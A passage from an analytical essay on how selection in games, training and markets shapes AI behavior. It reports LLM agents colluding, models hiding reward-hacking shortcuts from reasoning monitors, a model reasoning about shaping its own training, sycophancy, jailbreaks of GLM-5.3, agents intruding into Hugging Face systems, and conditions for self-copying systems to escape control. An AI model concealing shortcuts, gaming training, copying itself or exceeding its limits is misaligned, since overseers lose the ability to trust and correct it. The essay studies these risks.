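Pasichnyk concludes that moderate hardship encourages cooperation and extreme hardship destroys it. But the harshest game in the table ended after only 20 turns because just one agent was left, and it had the second-highest number of trades per turn. Most hardship levels were run only once, so the peak at moderate hardship could also be luck.

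In another run, half the agents could propose reproduction and the other half could accept or refuse. There were no attacks, compared with 76 in a survival game where agents used the same amount of food. Selection can't explain this difference, because only three offspring were born in 40 turns. They inherited attributes such as strength and speed, but the same model made every agent's decisions. The run also had a smaller grid, fewer turns and extra actions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reproduction rules.

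Behavior can also change from round to round without reproduction. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, gave agents a record of past choices and payoffs. In one game, eight agents running on Qwen3-8B decide whether to collude. If enough of them do, each colluder's capital grows by 20%. If too few do, each colluder loses 20%. Agents that don't collude neither gain nor lose. Colluding therefore increases an agent's capital on average if the chance of success is above 50%.

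When collusion needed four agents to succeed, the original model colluded 76.8% of the time. Training against collusion lowered this starting rate to 57.1% with one method and 35.7% with another, but the agents' behavior soon changed as they experienced which choices were rewarded. Over three rounds, collusion increased again when success required two or four agents, and declined, often to near zero, when it required six or eight.

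Experience also weakened a useful habit. Han and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model to use a coding tool on math problems, then gave it easy problems that it could solve more efficiently without the tool. In one version of the experiment, after five rounds of easy problems, tool use on hard problems had fallen from 57.3% to 17.2%, and accuracy from 59.2% to 45.2%.

### Training on what wins an audience

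*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether competing for an audience makes models less honest. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts based on real products, candidates and news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. Random variation in the model's writing supplied the alternatives, the audience selected among them, and training passed on the winning style.

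The table gives results for a method that also trained models to predict the audience's comments, and compares each trained model with its untrained original. GPT-4o checked the sales pitches for misrepresentation and the other texts for disinformation.

| Task and model | Contests won by trained model | False content before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
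| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False content increased in five of the six cases, although the instructions told the models to be truthful. The biggest increase was 189%, from about 17 posts containing disinformation to about 49, out of 1,024. Some of the smaller increases could be noise, since three checks of the untrained Llama's sales pitches found misrepresentation rates ranging from 1.8% to 2.5%. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people who had an age, income and education but no life story. Misrepresentation in sales increased again, by 18% on average, but disinformation in elections did not change on average.

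Real people also compared pitches from the trained and untrained Llama. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), very close to its result with the simulated audience. This is good evidence that the simulation predicted which pitches people like, but it doesn't show what customers would do after discovering that a claim was false.

### Separating selection from what the models already knew

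The digital soup began with random bytes, so human writing did not influence its replicators. Language models are trained on a lot of writing about cooperation, rivalry and deceit, and their behavior can change over several generations for reasons other than selection. The clearest evidence about selection therefore comes from the systems least like today's AI.

The Price equation can separate these causes in the donor game. In a hypothetical generation, agents give away 50% on average, and the six survivors give 52%. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and give 56%, so the next generation averages 54%. Exact copies of the survivors would have averaged 52%, so selection accounts for two percentage points of the increase and the model's rewriting for the other two.

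Vallinder and Hughes observed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. To measure this difference, they suggest comparing the strategies of new agents against a fixed background population. Another control would be to choose survivors by lottery instead of by wealth and keep everything else the same. If cooperation grew just as much, selection for wealth would not be the cause. The existing results suggest that the model matters a great deal, since the same survival rule led to more cooperation in most Claude runs and less in every GPT-4o run.

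The other experiments need controls of their own.

| Result | Possible cause other than selection | Control |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks in the reproduction game | The model associates courtship with peaceful behavior | Keep the grid, length and actions the same, but let chance decide who reproduces |
| More collusion after it succeeds | The model works out that collusion pays | Show agents the same choices with the payoffs shuffled |
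| More false content after training | Training on its own writing changes the model, whoever picks the texts | Train on versions picked at random |
| Better coding agents | The model can improve almost any agent it starts from | Choose parents at random from all working agents |

Models may also recognize a famous game and follow what people have written about it. Researchers could test for this by keeping the payoffs the same but presenting the game as something else, such as a dispute over server time.

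### From designed payoffs to real customers

The researchers also set the rules that determined which behaviors succeeded. In the donor game, a gift always doubles in value, and after the first round donors always see an accurate record. When gifts double, cooperation based on a simple reputation score requires donors to know a recipient's record more than half the time. When Vallinder and Hughes shortened the record from three past donations to one, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and no longer emerged among Gemini agents. Real AI agents will often deal with strangers whose records are missing or false.

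Such experiments are evidence about how models respond to a payoff, but not about how common that payoff is outside the experiment. A forecaster might think there is a 30% chance that a market will reward undetected false claims and a 60% chance that agents will start making them if it does, which gives an 18% chance of both. An experiment that raised the 60% to 90% would raise the chance of both to 27%. Raising it above 30% would require evidence that the market is more likely to reward such claims.

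Some of the missing payoffs would probably discourage dishonesty. The simulated customers in *Moloch's Bargain* never received a product, so they could not return a smartwatch after a pitch invented the claim that its case was silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize such inventions. Model providers can also intervene. OpenAI's service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o mini on election material, although they found no comparable restrictions on training for sales or social media engagement.

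El and Zou expect the simulation to become more realistic if people let AI agents do their shopping, because a sales model would then sell to buyers much like those in its training. Real shopping agents might still check claims against other sources or remember which sellers had misled them. The models in these experiments are also small or old by late-2026 standards, and results in the donor game differed widely even between models from the same year.

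A retailer could make the test more realistic by using actual purchases. It could train one model on the pitches that sold the most, a second on the pitches that led to the most sales after subtracting returns, and a third on pitches picked at random. It could then compare how often each model made false claims.

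## What selection has favored in real AI training and markets

Developers and customers already run a much larger and less controlled version of that retailer's experiment. Training strengthens whatever behavior scores well, companies choose which models to keep, and customers choose which to use. The clearest evidence about selection comes from training, because researchers can repeat a run and change one condition.

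### Traits that rise along with a reward

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies the Price equation to reinforcement learning by treating a model's possible answers as the population. The factor by which an update changes an answer's probability serves as that answer's relative fitness. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user, and an update multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.1 and of the others by 0.9. The share that agrees rises from 50% to 55%. An answer that agrees with the user does so whichever version of the model writes it, so the equation's transmission term is zero and selection accounts for the whole change.

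The test case was sycophancy, which in a chatbot means agreeing with users to please them. A small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, answered four-option arithmetic questions, and the prompts included someone's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when there were none, wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end. In every condition, the Price equation's estimate of the change was within 3.3 percentage points of the measured change.

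A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a suggestion that is right half the time is twice as accurate. Training rewarded correct answers, not agreement, but a model that was bad at arithmetic could get more answers right by agreeing with the suggestion. This is strong evidence that selection for correct answers can produce deference as a by-product. It is weaker evidence about flattery, because following a stranger's hint on an arithmetic test is not flattery.

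The method explains changes after they happen, because the calculation needs the model's probabilities both before and after each update. Soubki and colleagues therefore describe it as accounting. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Its stated aim is to test the verbal arguments that now dominate the subject. Buck Shlegeris, who helped devise the behavioral selection model, is a co-author.

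### A penalty that favored silence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for misbehavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to this reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as the developers intended.

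Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives figures from a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. As training went on, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

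If the 26% increase is accurate, the model later took 126 shortcuts for every 100 it took at the start.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Someone who counted only suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in mentions, but the ordinary reward for high scores could explain the increase in shortcuts without it.

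If a model earns one point for taking a shortcut and loses 0.3 for mentioning it, it scores highest by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. Training will strengthen that behavior whether or not the model has any motive to deceive. Ofria's digital organisms evolved to pass his speed test in much the same way. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

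### Models that reason about their own training

Højmark and Newman (2026), two researchers at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, studied GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* reports that the model occasionally reasons about how its actions will affect later models, in tests that mention neither training nor future models. For example, it reasons that a bad action now might be reinforced and become more likely later. It seems to be protecting goals that it believes its developers want. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training and keep those goals.

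Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this reasoning grew out of a habit of working out what graders want. OpenAI has observed such a habit in one of its models. By the end of capabilities training, the model sometimes reasoned so elaborately about tests and rewards that researchers couldn't tell whether it thought it was in training. If guessing what a grader wants raises scores, reinforcement learning will favor it. The models may instead have learned to reason this way from the many texts about AI training on the internet. Checking how often the reasoning appears at successive stages of training would help distinguish between the two explanations, and Højmark and Newman want developers to allow such checks.

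Even an honest model could reason this way. If it believes one answer is right but expects the grader to reward another, it might give the second answer so that training doesn't weaken its honesty. A model that only sought reward would give the same answer, so researchers couldn't infer the motive from the answer alone.

A model that learned to protect its traits from training would also protect that habit, so developers could find the habit harder to remove than flattery. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* refers to further evidence that models sometimes take later versions into account and describe them as their future selves. These reports show that models reason this way, but not how common the reasoning is or how often it changes their behavior.

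### What users reward

The best-known case of user approval shaping a model is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025. The updated model praised foolish plans and encouraged users' doubts and anger, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had been limiting sycophancy. Early trials with users had gone well, although some expert testers felt something was off.

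Users' ratings therefore selected for flattery during training, and then the developer selected against it. This fits both Hendrycks's worry that people will reward the wrong traits and Boudry and Friederich's reply that developers can reject the result. The developer corrected the problem quickly because the flattery was blatant, but a smaller increase might have drawn no complaints and remained in the model.

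Attachment among a small share of users later kept GPT-4o in service for about six more months. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and the company soon restored it for paying customers. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. It isn't clear that flattery caused the attachment, since users could also have missed the model's warmth or familiar style.

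Selection can change later models only if they inherit the traits users liked. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* suggests one way this could happen. OpenAI says that its specification of how models should behave looks only zero to three months ahead, but Forethought expects the targets in such documents to greatly influence much more powerful future models. If that is right, a trait can pass from one model to the next through a document, even when the developer trains the new model from scratch. The document could equally pass on a rule against a trait users may like, such as flattery.

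### Market pressure toward alignment

Buyers also have reasons to prefer honest models, since a coding agent that fakes its test results leaves its owner with broken software. Boudry quotes the analyst Will Rinehart, who argues that competition to release new models has created strong incentives to build better alignment tools. In December 2026, Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Boudry would predict this result. After the Google run, however, it matters whether a measurement of cheating is based on what models did or only on what they wrote.

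Developers can also select for good traits directly through training. In 2026, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction in realistic scenarios, and found that this improved models on several tests of alignment. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main result with an open model, GPT-OSS-20B. After 100 training steps, the model behaved better in subjects outside its training and was more resistant to prompts that told it to play a harmful character. Two other models improved much less, perhaps because the training data was not good enough for them or they had less room to improve.

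Some companies advertise their safeguards. The summary of Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the company's first open-weight model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests while complying with 81.5% of harmless ones. Zhipu AI took less care with GLM-5.3, which can build complete cyberattacks on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Zhipu AI, so they have a stake in the comparison. But the finding counts against any claim that the market forces every leading developer to make its models safe.

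As with airlines and nuclear power, the difference probably depends on who is harmed. Customers suffer when a model cheats on their tasks, but the victims of misuse are usually other people. We should therefore expect market pressure to improve reliability more dependably than it prevents misuse. Reflection AI's boast shows that reputation can also give companies a reason to prevent some harms to outsiders, and regulation could extend that pressure to more of them.

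None of this evidence isolates the effect of selection by customers, since developers might have reduced cheating because they wanted to, not because they had lost sales to more honest rivals.

### Copying without permission

The evidence so far concerns systems whose reproduction people control. Müller and colleagues cite self-copying tests showing that some systems could escape that control, but they describe the ability as "not yet a consequence of evolution".

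AI agents have also exceeded their intended limits in settings other than tests of copying. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was a serious failure of control, but it provides little evidence about selection because it involved many agents acting at about the same time, not successive generations in which successful variants multiplied.

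Blind selection requires at least three further things. The first is persistence, which means each copy must make at least one more, on average, before someone removes it. Suppose a feral system makes a new copy every 30 days. If defenders have a 5% chance of finding and removing any given copy each day, a copy lasts 20 days on average and makes 0.67 new ones, so the population dies out. If the chance is 2%, a copy lasts 50 days on average and makes 1.67 new ones, so the population grows.

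The second is heritable variation. Some part of the system, such as its instructions, stored notes or weights, has to change and then pass to the next copy. Weights are the hardest to change well. According to *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026), training each generation of models on the output of the previous one degrades them. Fresh data, merging and testing against a verifier can counteract this, but in present populations an operator, such as a company, decides whether to use them. A feral lineage would have no operator. Instructions are much easier to change, though changing them alters a system less deeply.

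The third is enough generations. If one copy in a million has a heritable 5% advantage, its descendants need about 283 generations to make up half the population. That would take nearly 24 years with monthly generations, but about nine months with daily ones. An agent that deliberately improved its own instructions could change faster, because it wouldn't have to wait for a useful variant to arise by chance.

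The traits a system starts with also matter. A reader of Boudry's essay points out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. An escaped AI system would likewise start with the traits its developers had selected. This is reassuring if the system was well behaved, but less so if criminals had already removed its safeguards.

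### What computer viruses can and can't show

Computer viruses have met the first requirement for decades. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a self-copying program that spread much faster than he had intended and disrupted about 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. Administrators cleared it within days, but later self-copying programs have lasted for years on computers that nobody updated.

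Computer viruses have met the condition of heritable variation much less well. As Boudry mentions, some alter their own code to escape detection, but this normally changes how the code looks, not what it does. In the 1990s, Microsoft Word also sometimes accidentally damaged viruses written as macros, which are small programs inside documents, while copying them. Some of the damaged copies still spread, so antivirus researchers had to treat them as new variants. The major advances still came from the people who wrote the viruses.

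This record is good evidence that software can copy itself for decades without evolving into something catastrophic. It applies only partly to AI, because AI agents can vary with less risk of breaking. A random change to ordinary code usually breaks the program, but a language model can often follow reworded or partly garbled instructions. AI agents can also write code, so they could do some of the work that virus authors do now.

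Large AI models are easier to contain than computer viruses because of their size. Early viruses took up a few kilobytes. Beam has 501.3 billion weights, so even at half a byte per weight, a copy needs about 250 gigabytes. It also needs expensive chips, whose owner might notice the unauthorized use. Smaller models are easier to hide but less capable. The history of viruses is therefore most reassuring about the largest models and would become less relevant if small models gained the same abilities.

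### Personas that spread through their users

The closest thing to a documented case of AI traits spreading without a developer choosing them involves personas, the characters that chatbots adopt in conversation. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay Adele Lopez posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2025, describes many examples. Starting that spring, some people who had long conversations with chatbots, usually GPT-4o, encountered a mystical persona that often wrote about spirals. With its encouragement, they posted manifestos online, along with prompts meant to bring out the same persona in other people's chatbots.

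These prompts could meet Lewontin's conditions. People copy them, chatbots and users reword them, and some wordings may attract more followers than others. No developer wanted a persona that recruited people, but users decided what to post, so the process was not completely blind. The personas could also have a simpler explanation. Copies of one model might produce similar characters in similar conversations without inheriting anything from each other.

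A researcher could test for selection by arranging the prompts by date and checking whether distinctive phrases passed from one to the next, whether later versions spread better than earlier ones, and whether the persona also appeared to people who had never seen a prompt. Even if selection was at work, the personas relied on a model they could not copy. Their prompts might work on other chatbots, but OpenAI controlled GPT-4o, the model they mainly ran on, and removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026.
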